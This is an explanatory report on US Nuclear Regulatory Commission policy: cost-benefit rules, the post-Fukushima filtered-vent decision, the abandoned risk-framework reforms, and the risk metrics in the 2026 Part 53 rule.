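This split comes from two lawsuits by the Union of Concerned Scientists. In 1987 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit struck down the NRC's 1985 backfit rule because its wording could have let the agency consider costs when deciding what adequate protection requires. The court held that the Atomic Energy Act forbids this but allows the NRC to weigh costs for measures that go beyond adequate protection. The NRC rewrote the rule to match, and the same court upheld it in 1989.

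The rule exempts three kinds of requirement from cost-benefit analysis: those that bring a plant into compliance, those that ensure adequate protection, and those that redefine what protection is adequate. For anything else, the staff must show a "substantial increase" in overall protection that justifies the direct and indirect costs. Unlike Britain's gross-disproportion test, the rule does not tilt the balance toward safety. In NRC's 2012 paper *Evaluation of Options*, the staff warned that officials should decide what adequate protection requires without considering costs, and should not claim that a measure is needed for adequate protection because it has failed on cost.

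According to the NRC history, the Commission has said that "substantial" means "important or significant in a large amount, extent, or degree", but it has set no threshold. A cheap measure with a trivial benefit therefore fails, even if its ratio of benefit to cost is high.

### The safety-goal screen

To judge whether an increase in protection is substantial, the staff usually start with a screen based on the safety goals. They estimate how much the requirement would reduce the mean CDF. A reduction of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year or more is clearly substantial, since it is at least as large as the whole CDF benchmark.

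For smaller reductions, the staff also look at the chance that, after core damage, the containment fails early or radioactive material bypasses it. If that chance is above 0.1, they give the proposal more attention. Suppose better pumps would cut the CDF by 3 × 10⁻⁵ at each of two plants. If the containment fails early in 2% of core damage accidents at one plant and 30% at the other, the pumps prevent 6 × 10⁻⁷ early releases a year at the first and 9 × 10⁻⁶ at the second, or 15 times as many. Depending on both the reduction in CDF and the chance of early containment failure or bypass, the staff go on to costs and benefits, ask a senior manager to decide, or stop.

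The screen cannot assess equipment that works only after the core is damaged, because such equipment does not change the core damage frequency. The NRC's guidelines tell the staff to judge proposals for such equipment case by case and add that there have been few of them.

### Dollars per person-rem

If a proposal passes the screen, the staff convert the radiation dose it would avert into dollars. The NRC first needed a price in 1975, when deciding how much equipment plants should install to limit routine emissions. Available studies gave values from $10 to $980 per person-rem. According to the NRC's 2022 reassessment of the price, the Commission found no consensus and adopted $1,000 as an interim measure. The regulation on routine emissions still contains that figure. The Commission used it again in the 1983 trial of the safety goals and dropped it from the final policy, but the staff kept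 applying it.

Since 1995 the NRC has derived the price by multiplying the value of a statistical life by the risk of cancer death per rem. The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to lower their chance of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death, so the value is $9 million. Economists estimate it mainly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. These estimates can be biased. For instance, cool-headed workers may be more productive as well as more willing to take risks, so their pay would reflect their productivity as well as the danger.

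| Year | Value of a statistical life | Risk per person-rem | Product | Price adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Not used | Not used | None | $1,000 |
| 1995 | $3 million | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ | $2,190 | $2,000 |
| 2022 | $9.0 million, in 2014 dollars | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ | $5,220 | $5,200, in 2014 dollars |

The $9.0 million is the average of the values that the Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) use. The risk figure fell partly because the 1995 figure included nonfatal cancers and hereditary harm, while the new one, from the EPA, covers only cancer deaths. To test how much the price affects the result, analysts repeat the calculation with $2,600 and $7,800. The top of that range is a little low, since the EPA's 90% interval for the cancer risk alone would allow about $9,000. The price is not meant for doses high enough to kill someone quickly.

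The NRC was slow to make the change. In *Proposed Revision to NUREG-1530*, McCree (2017) asked the Commission in January 2017 to approve the new report, and the NRC published it in February 2022. By then, the $2,000 that the staff had used since 1995 had lost almost half its value to inflation.

In November 2025 the 2022 report was still the latest on the NRC's list of revisions. Its formula for yearly updates multiplies the price by inflation and by the square root of income growth. With 2024 prices and earnings, the formula gives about $8,300. This is probably too high, because the NRC's worked example calculates "real" income growth from earnings not adjusted for inflation, which counts part of the inflation twice. Correcting for that gives about $7,200.

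### A worked example, with discounting

Suppose an upgrade would reduce the core damage frequency (CDF) by 1 in 100,000 per year at a plant with 20 years left to run, and that an accident there would expose the public to 1 million person-rem. The upgrade would avert 10⁻⁵ × 1,000,000 × 20, or 200 person-rem on average. At $5,200 per person-rem, that reduction is worth $1.04 million. A dose of 200 person-rem corresponds to about 0.12 cancer deaths.

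The staff then discount later benefits, because a dollar in the future is worth less than a dollar now. They multiply the yearly benefit by (1 − e^(−*rt*))/*r*, where *r* is the discount rate and *t* is the number of years left. At 3% over 20 years this factor is about 15, so a yearly benefit of $52,000 is worth $780,000 today. At 7%, the other rate the staff use, it is worth $560,000.

The NRC also counts avoided damage to property outside the plant. If the accident would cause $10 billion of such damage, preventing it is worth $100,000 a year, or $1.5 million after discounting at 3%. The total benefit is then about $2.3 million, so an upgrade costing $2 million would pass, although the health benefit alone covers less than half of its cost.

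With only five years left, the discount factor falls from 15 to 4.6, and the same upgrade would fail the cost-benefit test. The neighbors of an old plant face the same risk each year as the neighbors of a newer one, but the NRC is less likely to be able to justify an improvement for them. This makes economic sense if the plant closes on time, but if the owner renews the license, the analysis will have left out years in which the upgrade would have been useful.

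### Filtered vents after Fukushima

The United States has reactors similar to those that melted at Fukushima. They are boiling-water reactors with containments known as Mark I and Mark II. After core damage, steam and hydrogen can build up until the containment bursts. Operators can open a vent to relieve the pressure, but this releases radioactive material unless a filter catches it. *US orders its nuclear sites to upgrade vents* (Daly, 2013) reports that Japan and much of Europe require filters.

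In March 2012 the NRC ordered more reliable vents at 31 American reactors. It treated this as a matter of adequate protection, because venting can help prevent core damage, so it did not consider costs. The staff then considered two further steps, a vent that would still work after core damage and the same vent with a filter, and analyzed both as improvements beyond adequate protection. The safety-goal screen did not apply, so senior managers decided that the proposals deserved a full comparison of costs and benefits.

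The NRC staff assumed a core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, 25 years of remaining operation, a 3% discount rate and the old price of $2,000 per person-rem. The figures are for one reactor.

| | Vent that works after core damage | The same vent with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Public dose averted | $150,000 | $290,000 |
| Worker dose averted | $11,000 | $19,000 |
| Offsite property saved | $348,000 | $600,000 |
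| Onsite property saved | $268,000 | $430,000 |
| **Total benefit** | **$0.78 million** | **$1.34 million** |
| **Total cost** | **$2.03 million** | **$16.13 million** |
| Total benefit if the CDF is ten times higher | $7.8 million | $13.4 million |

The filtered vent would cost 12 times its benefit. Even if the core damage frequency were ten times higher, its cost would still exceed its benefit, while the unfiltered vent would easily justify its cost. Adding the filter would cost about $14 million more and add $0.56 million in benefit. Power Magazine reports other estimates of $30 million or more for the equipment.

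The price of a person-rem makes little difference to this result. At $5,200, the benefit of the filtered vent is still only about $1.8 million. The staff's assumption about how much radioactive material water traps matters much more. In these reactors, gas on its way to the vent normally passes through a large pool, which traps much of the material before it reaches any filter. The staff also ran a very pessimistic case in which the pool and the containment sprays trapped little. In that case the filter averted nearly 4 million person-rem per accident, about ten times as much as in the main case, and the benefit was $2.8 million. A simulation of a large release on similarly pessimistic assumptions gave economic damage of $33 billion. Averting all of it would be worth $11.6 million.

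Together with the savings on the site, this brings the benefit to about $15 million, close to the cost. At $5,200 per person-rem, the benefit would be about $19 million, and the filter would pass the cost-benefit test. These figures assume that every core damage accident follows the pessimistic course and that the filter averts all the economic damage, so they are closer to upper bounds than to estimates. But they show that the case for filters depended far more on how well a pool of water works than on the dollar value assigned to a life.

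### Can judgment rescue a measure that fails on numbers?

The staff recommended filters anyway, for reasons quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents*. They conceded that the quantified benefits did not exceed the costs, but they thought that qualitative factors justified the filters. These factors included the importance of containment to defense in depth, uncertainty, hydrogen control, accidents at several reactors at once, emergency planning and foreign practice. The Commission had given some support for this approach in 1993, when it said that qualitative arguments, including consistency with international standards, could help to show a substantial increase in safety.

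Pilgrim Watch, a citizens' group, supported the staff and argued that existing PRA tools were inadequate. The ACRS preferred to develop a performance standard that owners could meet with pools, sprays, filters or some combination. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Letter to the Honorable Allison M. Macfarlane* (2013) urged the NRC's chairman to compare American and Japanese requirements before imposing new ones. The NRC commissioners asked their staff for earlier cases in which qualitative factors had justified a measure that failed the quantitative cost-benefit test.

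On March 19, 2013, the Commission declined to order filters and chose what *NRC To Improve Post-Fukushima Venting Requirements For BWRs* (Dalton, 2013) calls "a two-track approach". The NRC would order vents that work after core damage, and the staff would begin a rulemaking on how these reactors should cool molten debris and retain radioactive material. According to the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, Chairman Allison Macfarlane cast the only vote for the filter order. In March 2015 the Commission told the staff to quantify costs and benefits as far as possible and to rely on qualitative factors only in the limited cases where it lacked the data or methods to quantify them. That August the Commission ended the rulemaking, leaving the vent order in force without a filter requirement.

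The argument against the staff is that a test with no limit on qualitative factors excludes nothing, since an official who wants a measure can always list enough of them. In the staff's defense, some real benefits have no agreed price, and leaving them out amounts to pricing them at zero. One way to judge between these arguments is to calculate how large the omitted benefits would have to be to justify the measure. The filtered vent's quantified benefits fell short of its cost by about $14.8 million per reactor. To close that gap at the staff's CDF and discount rate, the omitted factors would have to be worth about $42 billion per accident, more than all the damage in the pessimistic simulation.

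Some of the staff's factors cannot help fill that gap. The staff had already tested uncertainty about the CDF and the pool in their calculations, so adding it again would count it twice. Foreign practice is evidence that other experts reached a different judgment, but it is not a benefit in itself. The calculations did leave out the benefit of easier decisions in an emergency, when officials who know that a release will be filtered have less reason to hesitate. An engineering consultant quoted in Power Magazine said that delays in venting led to hydrogen explosions at Fukushima. A severe accident might also force other reactors across the country to close, as happened in Japan. That could cost tens of billions of dollars, but a filter might not prevent it, because a melted core alone could be enough to close them.

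The Commission's choice is therefore defensible on the staff's best estimates, and it also fits the agency's usual practice. According to the NRC report of 2022, officials typically give other considerations more weight when costs and benefits are close, for example within a factor of five. The unfiltered vent cost 2.6 times its benefit, so the Commission could reasonably use its judgment, whereas the filtered vent was well outside that range.

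### Land and property

The NRC has changed how it counts damage outside the plant. Its value of $1,000 per person-rem originally covered only health effects, but in 1985 the staff decided that it was enough to cover property damage too. In 1995, according to the NRC's summary of that year's report, the agency limited the new $2,000 value to health effects and began discounting it. Analysts have since estimated property damage separately.

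The combined price appears to have been too low, judging by the 2012 figures. In the staff's main case, the filtered vent would avert about 410,000 person-rem and $1.7 billion of offsite property damage per accident. At $1,000 per person-rem, the two benefits together would have counted as $410 million. Even doubled for inflation since 1985, that is only about half of the property damage alone.

Dose and property damage also depend on each other. The staff assumed that people would return home once the projected dose fell below a limit such as 500 millirem a year. With a stricter limit, fewer people would get cancer but more would lose their homes and businesses. Some losses are counted as neither dose nor property damage. In 1985 an NRC steering group recommended leaving non-economic harm to lakes, farmland, endangered species and burial grounds out of the safety goals because it was too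 hard to quantify.

After Fukushima, the staff asked the Commission whether economic damage should have a larger role. According to the NRC history, most of the ACRS wanted to explore changes to the regulatory framework, which might have included a policy on property damage modeled on the safety goals. Three members wanted only to improve the guidance on cost-benefit analysis. On March 20, 2013, the day after the vote on filters, the Commission chose to improve the guidance. It added that economic consequences should not be "treated as equivalent in regulatory character" to adequate protection. The economic loss from an accident that could ruin a region without killing many people therefore counts only in the cost-benefit analysis, where the staff multiply it by a small probability.

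### Do small probabilities rule out every safeguard?

A critic can make the more general objection that this multiplication leads the method to reject almost everything. At a plant with a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 25 years left, certain prevention of a $10 billion accident is worth only $3.5 million. The method rejects any safeguard that costs more, even one that makes core damage impossible.

The reply is that this result is expected if the plants are already safe. Over 25 years, the filtered vent would avert about 205 person-rem at each reactor, or 0.12 cancer deaths. Even after subtracting the value of the property it would save, the vent costs more than $120 million per death averted, while other federal agencies value an averted death at around $9 million. The same money could save more lives elsewhere, although nobody would make the owner spend it that way. The public's basic protection also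 does not depend on this calculation.

This is a good reply if the CDF is roughly right. The filtered vent breaks even at a CDF of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is more than twice the highest recent American estimate but lower than the 4 × 10⁻⁴ rate from Cochran's shorter list of accidents worldwide. The staff's mean CDF allows for known uncertainties but not for accidents missing from the model, and containment equipment is there partly to limit the harm from those accidents.

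A cost-benefit analysis is therefore a more convincing reason to reject a second backup pump than to reject a filter. If the commissioners had believed that a containment without a filter left too little defense against unforeseen accidents, they could have redefined adequate protection to include a filter. They would then have had to require filters regardless of cost.

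## Why did plans to rebuild regulation around risk after Fukushima fail?

The vote on filtered vents settled one question about one type of reactor. After Fukushima, the NRC also considered whether to rebuild its whole approach to accidents beyond the design basis. It spent five years on that question and kept its existing approach.

### The patchwork

In March 2011 the Commission set up a task force of senior staff to review the agency's rules within 90 days. In *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*, Miller, Cubbage and colleagues (2011) concluded that American plants could keep running without imminent risk to the public, but they called the NRC's requirements for the rarer accidents a "patchwork".

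The AEC drew up its list of design-basis events in the 1960s and 1970s. When engineers later recognized another danger, the NRC usually left the list alone and wrote a separate rule. It did so in the 1980s for station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power, and justified the rule as a safety improvement worth its cost. In other cases it relied on voluntary industry measures, including severe accident management guidelines, which tell operators what to do once the core is badly damaged. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC required plants to prepare for large fires and explosions, this time treating the requirement as a matter of adequate protection.

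Inspectors spent less time on the separate rules than on the design basis. They spent little on the voluntary measures because they had no requirement to inspect against. When inspectors checked the severe accident guidelines after Fukushima, they found that owners had implemented them unevenly.

The task force's first recommendation was to replace the patchwork with a "logical, systematic, and coherent regulatory framework" that balanced defense in depth and risk. Requirements for accidents beyond the design basis would go into one part of the regulations, as an "extended design basis" with its own quality standards. PRA would help sort events by frequency, and the strictest standards would apply to the more likely events. Miller and colleagues thought Level 1 and Level 2 analyses would be enough for this.

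The new framework was meant to help the Commission decide what to require. It would not by itself have added or removed any requirement, but the task force expected new requirements to follow. The task force wanted the Commission to treat the extended design basis as essential to adequate protection, as it had treated the measures after September 11, so that owners would have to comply whatever the cost.

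Rebuilding regulation around risk was an old idea. A 1980 study of the Three Mile Island accident, done for the NRC, had recommended a longer list of design-basis accidents and much more reliance on quantitative risk analysis. The agency responded with about 120 actions per plant. It later withdrew some that staff had never put through a structured review, because they did little for safety.

### The Apostolakis proposal

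Shortly before Fukushima, Chairman Gregory Jaczko asked George Apostolakis, a risk analyst and NRC commissioner, how the agency should regulate in 10 to 15 years' time. A second task force took up the question, covering medical and industrial materials, waste and transport as well as reactors. It considered a purely deterministic approach and a single numerical risk criterion, and chose neither. Its report, *A Proposed Risk Management Regulatory Framework* (Apostolakis, Lui and colleagues, 2012), proposed that the NRC describe its whole job as managing risk.

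They gave this a goal with two parts. The NRC should make sure that each use of nuclear material has barriers, controls and trained people suited to the hazard, and that the remaining risk is acceptably low if some or all of these fail. The second part addressed the lack of guidance they had found at the NRC on how much defense in depth is enough. With this goal, an official could estimate the risk that remains after a barrier fails, and stop adding barriers once it is low enough.

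Every program would follow the same decision process: identify the issue, list the options, analyze them, deliberate, carry out the decision and monitor the results. Regulatory Guide 1.174 already set out a similar process for changes to reactor licenses.

For power reactors, Apostolakis and colleagues wanted to revise the list of design-basis events using PRA and operating experience. They also proposed a "design-enhancement category" between the design basis and the residual risk, the risk from events so unlikely that the NRC would require nothing for them. Owners would measure safety in this category by the risk at each site and update the results periodically. The NRC would consider costs.

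The two task forces disagreed about whether the NRC should consider cost when requiring protection against rare accidents. Miller and colleagues wanted to make such protection part of adequate protection, which the NRC requires regardless of cost, while Apostolakis and colleagues put it in a category where the NRC considers cost.

### A long blackout under each scheme

A prolonged loss of power at one plant crosses several of the old legal categories.

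| Stage | NRC's approach before Fukushima | Extended design basis (Miller and colleagues) | Design-enhancement category (Apostolakis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power fails and the diesel generators start | Design-basis requirement with strict quality assurance | Largely unchanged | Design basis, after a review of the list |
| The diesels fail too, and power is off for some hours | Separate rule, without the strict quality assurance | Required, with a common quality standard | Required if the risk at the site justifies the cost |
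| Power stays off for days | No specific rule | Required, with a common quality standard | Required if the risk at the site justifies the cost |
| The core melts | Voluntary guidelines | Required, with a common quality standard | Required if the risk at the site justifies the cost |

Suppose a set of portable pumps and generators costs $3 million and would prevent nine in ten of the core damage accidents that long blackouts cause. Such accidents have a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year at a plant on a flood plain and 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year at a plant on high ground. Each plant has 20 years left, and an accident would cause 1 million person-rem and $10 billion of property damage, as in the upgrade example in the previous section. At $5,200 per person-rem and a 3% discount rate, the equipment is worth about $4.1 million at the first plant and $41,000 at the second.

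If half the country's plants are like the first and half like the second, the average benefit is about $2.1 million. A rule for all plants would fail the cost-benefit test, although half of them should have the equipment. A site-specific requirement would let the NRC order it only for the plants on flood plains. If the Commission made the equipment part of adequate protection, every plant would have to buy it.

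The site-specific approach looks best here, but it depends on the flood estimates. If an owner's PRA leaves out the largest waves, as Japanese studies did before 2011, the owner will not have to install pumps at the plant that most needs them. Apostolakis and colleagues recommended a consistent method for estimating earthquakes, floods and other external hazards, which would make such mistakes less likely. Requiring the pumps at every plant wastes money at some, but it works even if nobody knows which plant is in danger.

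### The staff's smaller version

In August 2011 the Commission separated the first recommendation from the task force's other eleven and asked for a staff paper on it within 18 months. The staff took more than two years and considered options ranging from changing nothing to creating a new category of requirements. By the time they finished, the NRC had ordered plant owners to prepare for a long loss of power, with measures including portable equipment, and was reassessing earthquake and flood hazards at every site.

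Satorius (2013), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Recommendation for the Disposition of Recommendation 1*, sent the commissioners three proposals in place of the full rebuild:

- The staff would create a "design-basis extension" category through internal guidance, without a new regulation. The guidance would tell staff what to specify in future requirements, such as performance goals, quality standards and reporting. It would apply to plants in general, not site by site.
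- The Commission would issue a policy statement on defense in depth, with criteria for deciding when a plant has enough.
- The staff would check the most important voluntary measures, and give credit for such measures in cost-benefit analyses only if owners were highly likely to keep them up.

Satorius argued that the full rebuild would do little to improve safety and could take people away from more useful work, especially since the new equipment would already reduce the risk. He thought a search for weaknesses at each site would probably not meet the backfit rule's requirement of a substantial increase in protection. He expected only modest safety benefits from his own three proposals, and told the commissioners that keeping the existing framework was "viable and acceptable".

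The commissioners had little reason to act. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought the staff's discussion of probabilistic risk assessment seemed biased toward limited use of the method, and the staff agreed with the committee that the proposals would bring only limited improvement. Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review in 1978, urged the NRC to adopt a long-term program. The agency acknowledged in its February 2014 reply that the staff's proposals did not go that far.

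The staff's cost argument was also weak. Their estimates left out future savings, and Apostolakis pointed out that they seemed to have included the cost of fire and earthquake PRAs that owners were already developing for other reasons. A framework that imposes no new requirements can hardly pass a test that measures added safety. The staff had no way to estimate its benefit, which would come from better decisions about hazards that nobody has yet recognized.

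### The votes of 2014

The commissioners' votes and reasons are in NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2014).

| Commissioner | New category | Policy on defense in depth | Voluntary measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison Macfarlane (chairman) | Move it into the wider work on risk management | Move it into the wider work | Approve |
| George Apostolakis | Reject as proposed, and reconsider with the wider work | Move it into the wider work | Approve |
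| William Magwood | Reject | Wait for the wider work | Only check existing measures |
| William Ostendorff | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Kristine Svinicki | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Only Ostendorff wanted to go ahead with the new category as the staff had designed it, calling it "a modest and prudent step". He said the staff had struggled to decide what quality standards should apply to the portable equipment and the new water-level instruments for spent fuel pools, and that guidance of this kind would have made those decisions clearer.

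Apostolakis opposed the category because it was too small. The staff had not explained how to decide which events belonged in it, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended engineering judgment and both deterministic and probabilistic analysis. He also objected to treating all plants alike, and cited two sister reactors at Indian Point in New York that differed in their levels and sources of risk. Macfarlane worried that a category for future requirements would leave existing plants with the weaknesses that Miller and colleagues had described.

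Magwood and Svinicki thought the existing system had proved itself. Magwood said the NRC already had authority to regulate events beyond the design basis and had sometimes done so. He called a middle category "pointless, extraneous, and confusing". Svinicki doubted the work would be cheap, because the NRC's cost estimates for several recent changes had "understated reality by orders of magnitude". A senior manager had asked her to help give the staff room to finish their existing safety work.

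She also objected on legal grounds that the category would mix requirements for adequate protection with others that the NRC could impose only if they were worth their cost. If the staff set it up through internal guidance, they would be developing a basis for future regulation without the public comment that rulemaking requires. She feared that they would end up redefining adequate protection, which is the Commission's job. Owners also could not tell from the category alone whether they could contest a requirement because of its cost. Satorius had partly dealt with the mixing of the two kinds by proposing that each future requirement state which kind it was.

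Four of the five commissioners supported at least checking whether owners were keeping up voluntary measures. Magwood and Svinicki feared that closer regulation would discourage the industry from volunteering. Svinicki added that uneven use of the severe accident guidelines did not prove that the guidelines would have failed. That is true, but the NRC had sometimes accepted voluntary measures in place of a requirement, so it needed to know whether owners were following them.

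Industry opinion was divided too. Roy Linthicum of Exelon, who chaired a risk committee for owners of pressurized-water reactors, told the commissioners that the staff's plan would add regulation without letting owners use plant-specific PRAs to get relief from rules of little value. He thought a well-designed version would give owners a reason to build better models.

### The second closing, and what survived

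Three commissioners had wanted to leave the first two proposals, or at least the questions behind them, to the wider work on risk management. Satorius had expected the Commission's decision on his paper to guide that work, so each reform depended on progress in the other. Apostolakis and colleagues had warned that their plan needed a long-term commitment from the Commission and senior managers, but Jaczko, who had asked for the plan, left the agency before the 2014 vote.

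The staff returned to the subject at a public meeting in May 2015. Their slides, NRC's *Staff Recommendations Regarding a Risk Management Regulatory Framework* (2015), covered options for reactors, a second look at the first two proposals, and an example of an agency-wide policy statement. That December, the staff sent the commissioners their final paper with a formal non-concurrence, the agency's procedure for recording internal disagreement. The Commission's decision, dated March 9, 2016 in NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2015 Commission Papers*, ended the effort without a new framework.

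The specific measures lasted, and in 2019 the NRC put the substance of its order on long power losses into a regulation, "Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events". The title uses a phrase that Miller and colleagues had called vague and often misunderstood. The NRC staff also supplied some of the missing guidance on defense in depth. In January 2014 Tony Pietrangelo of the Nuclear Energy Institute had suggested explaining how defense in depth fits the decision criteria in Regulatory Guide 1.174, and the staff expanded that guide's treatment of it in 2018. For new reactors, the staff included requirements for beyond-design-basis events in a draft of Part 53.

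### Was the existing system good enough?

The best evidence for Magwood and Svinicki's position is that the NRC issued its main orders within about a year of the accident, using powers it already had. Under the mixed system, the NRC had also recognized the danger of blackouts decades earlier, partly through risk assessments. A rebuild would have occupied many of the same experts for years, and nobody had shown that it would find a danger the existing programs would miss.

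But the NRC was responding to an accident that had already happened in another country. Svinicki said the Commission had left the first recommendation until last so that it could judge how well its processes had handled the lessons from Japan. That was a fair test of how the agency deals with a known problem, but Miller and colleagues were more concerned with the next unexpected one. Under the same processes, American plants before 2011 had no specific rule for a blackout lasting days.

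The Commission had good reason to refuse the whole rebuild on the evidence it had, but its case against a common set of standards for rare accidents was weaker. Svinicki herself wrote that the staff were deciding how to regulate such events in three rulemakings then under way without a policy from the Commission, and she asked for guidelines within six months. A narrow regulation, adopted after public comment, could have supplied the standards and met her legal objection. It would still have needed a rule for choosing which events to cover, which the staff left out.

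The NRC has found it much easier to add to its mixed system than to reorganize it. Regulatory Guide 1.174 and the rule on sorting equipment by risk both succeeded as voluntary options for owners, and the blackout order dealt with a danger everyone had just seen. A reorganization has neither advantage, and it disrupts arrangements that owners and inspectors understand in return for benefits that are hard to demonstrate in advance.

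The next attempt at large-scale change came from outside the agency, when a May 2025 executive order required the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. Power Magazine describes the reactor licensing proposal that followed in July 2026 as a bundle of 17 separate measures, ranging from the legal definition of "construction" to emergency planning. The NRC presented the proposal as a way to modernize Parts 50 and 52.

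## Should numerical risk objectives be written into the rules?

Since 1986 the NRC has kept its health objectives in a policy statement. The staff tried to write them into the regulations when drafting Part 53, the optional licensing framework for new reactors, but the Commission refused. Under the final rule, which took effect on April 29, 2026, each applicant proposes its own measure of the plant's total risk and the level the plant should meet.

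Congress ordered the new framework in 2019. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), the NRC had written its existing rules mainly for reactors cooled by ordinary water, and developers of other types needed exemptions from requirements that did not fit their designs. A health objective is appealing in a framework for every technology because the risk of death is a measure that applies to any reactor.

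### Why the staff wanted the objectives in the rule

The staff's 2023 draft had two parts. Framework B resembled the older rules, which some developers preferred because other countries regulate in a similar way. Framework A relied much more on risk analysis, and its section 53.220 made the health objectives one of several criteria for events other than design-basis accidents.

The staff gave their reasons in NRC's *Alternative Approaches Considered for Selected Topics*. The older rules contain detailed requirements for emergency cooling, reactor protection and electric power, and the finding of adequate protection rests on their combined effect. Framework A replaced many of those requirements with broad statements of what the plant must achieve. The staff argued that, without a fixed standard for total risk, the framework would have no equivalent to that combined effect. They did not want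 the finding of adequate protection to rest on the objectives alone.

This is a better argument for a binding number than any the Commission faced in 1990, when it rejected numerical licensing standards. Every plant then had to meet the detailed requirements anyway, so the NRC could manage without a number for total risk.

The ACRS and outside commenters repeatedly questioned the plan. Some wanted surrogates such as CDF in the rule instead, but the staff answered that these do not suit every design. Others wanted new safety goals, or no standard for total risk in the regulations.

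### The frequency-consequence target

Framework A built on NEI 18-04, guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute that the NRC endorsed in 2020. Under this guidance, the applicant lists the plant's possible event sequences, estimates how often each would happen and what dose it would give someone at the site boundary, and plots both on a graph. A line on the graph, called the frequency-consequence target, shows which sequences need the most attention. The line passes through 1 rem at a frequency of 1 in 100 per plant-year and 25 rem at 1 in 10,000.

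The accident at the second point is 100 times rarer than the one at the first, but its dose may be only 25 times larger, so the target is stricter about large doses than a fixed limit on the product of frequency and dose would be. The line between the two points is straight on a logarithmic graph, so a sequence with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 has a target of 5 rem.

When the NRC endorsed the guidance, it cautioned that the target is not an acceptance criterion. One reason is that the result depends on how the analyst divides up the accidents. Suppose a pipe failure happens once in 1,000 years and gives a dose of 10 rem, twice the target. If the analyst splits it into ten versions according to where the pipe breaks, each happens once in 10,000 years and has a target of 25 rem. All ten are now well below the target, although the plant is no safer. NEI 18-04 also compares the plant's total risk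 with the health objectives, and splitting an accident does not change the total.

A target can easily turn into a limit as people reuse it. NEI 18-04 describes its frequency-consequence (F-C) target as a tool for focusing attention. When the NRC staff quoted that sentence in 2023, they replaced "F-C Target" with "acceptance criteria for licensing events", and a footnote attributed the change to differences in terminology. The final rule requires applicants to define "evaluation criteria" for individual events or categories of events, and lets them set the values.

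### The Commission's 2024 decision

Commissioner Annie Caputo wanted to delete the paragraph containing the health objectives. She called them risk-based limits in *Summary of Commissioner Caputo’s Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021* and cited the 1990 decision against using the goals for individual plants. She also argued that the NRC must consider cost in any regulatory action beyond what adequate protection requires.

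Her objection about cost is weaker for a new design than for an existing plant, because a designer can still change the drawings. The NRC can also weigh the cost of a limit once, when it writes the rule. It did a cost-benefit analysis for Part 53 as a whole, and cited that analysis when a commenter claimed that section 53.220 conflicted with a Supreme Court decision on regulatory costs.

On March 4, 2024, the Commission's secretary, Carrie Safford, told the staff that the commissioners had rejected both Framework B and writing the health objectives into the rules. Applicants would instead propose a "comprehensive" risk metric or set of metrics and explain how they calculated it. As far as practicable, it should approximate the plant's total risk from all hazards in all operating modes. Applicants could use simplified methods if they justified them, and would have to address uncertainty.

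The commissioners also limited the metric's role. Meeting it would not by itself show adequate protection, and an owner would not have to demonstrate compliance continuously. A plant would not be in violation just because taking a pump out of service for repairs temporarily raised the risk. But the commissioners asked the staff to find ways to stop an owner from changing an approved metric without permission. They also wanted public comment on whether to codify metrics once the agency had more experience.

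Utility Dive reported that a Republican senator and a Democratic senator praised the decision. Patrick White of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, who wrote the report on risk metrics discussed earlier, called it an important step toward a flexible and predictable framework.

### What the final rule requires

The proposed rule of October 2024 followed the Commission's direction, and the final text kept that approach. Section 53.220 in the eCFR, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, requires an applicant's risk analysis to include "comprehensive risk metrics that satisfy associated risk performance objectives". The objectives must be acceptable to the NRC and "provide an appropriate level of safety". The metric is the quantity the applicant calculates, such as a neighbor's yearly risk of death, and the objective is the value it should not exceed.

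The explanatory text published with the rule names the 1986 health objectives as one acceptable choice. The NRC (2026) repeated in its answers to public comments that applicants may propose others, and that Part 53 does not require them to use even the qualitative safety goals. It also distinguished the "appropriate level of safety" that the metric must provide from adequate protection, which depends on the requirements as a whole.

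Suppose a developer proposes that an accident giving a neighbor more than 25 rem should happen less than once in a million years. If such accidents typically gave 30 rem, hardly anyone would die soon afterward, and the plant would easily meet the early-death objective. If they gave doses that killed half the neighbors, each neighbor's risk would be 5 in 10 million a year, exactly at the objective. If they killed all the neighbors, the risk would be twice the objective. To judge whether the developer's number is strict enough, an official must work out its effect on health and compare the result with some standard, and the 1986 objectives are the obvious choice.

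In *Part 53*, the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power, predicts that most applicants will choose established benchmarks to reduce their regulatory risk. It calls this "an implicit standard without the clarity of an explicit one". The NRC denies that mentioning the health objectives will turn them into de facto requirements. Nobody has to use them, but the prediction is plausible because an applicant who proposes a new metric must defend it as well as the design.

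### Predictability and accountability

People who otherwise disagreed about nuclear power wanted a number written into the rule. One commenter on the proposed rule wanted the health objectives included, arguing that health should come before efficiency. Another, Tom Gurdziel, asked for a number for acceptable risk. A commenter listed as UCS, presumably the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought the requirement was too subjective to ensure that new reactors would be as safe as existing ones. The NRC replied that the rule was clear enough to ensure comparable safety.

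Another commenter objected that the NRC could hold similar applicants to different standards. The commenter added that the agency's own risk metrics had taken years of research and several layers of approval, so a company could not reasonably be expected to develop a metric and get it approved during a single license review. The NRC acknowledged that past efforts had been slow and costly, and referred applicants to the existing goals and to guidance.

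When the NRC announced the rule in March, it promised "clearer, more predictable pathways to approval" (NRC, 2026). But the staff did not publish their draft guide to acceptable metrics, NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), until August 20, almost four months after the rule took effect. The comment period ended on September 21. The first applicants therefore had to begin work before the NRC had settled which metrics it would accept, the question that most affects the rule's predictability.

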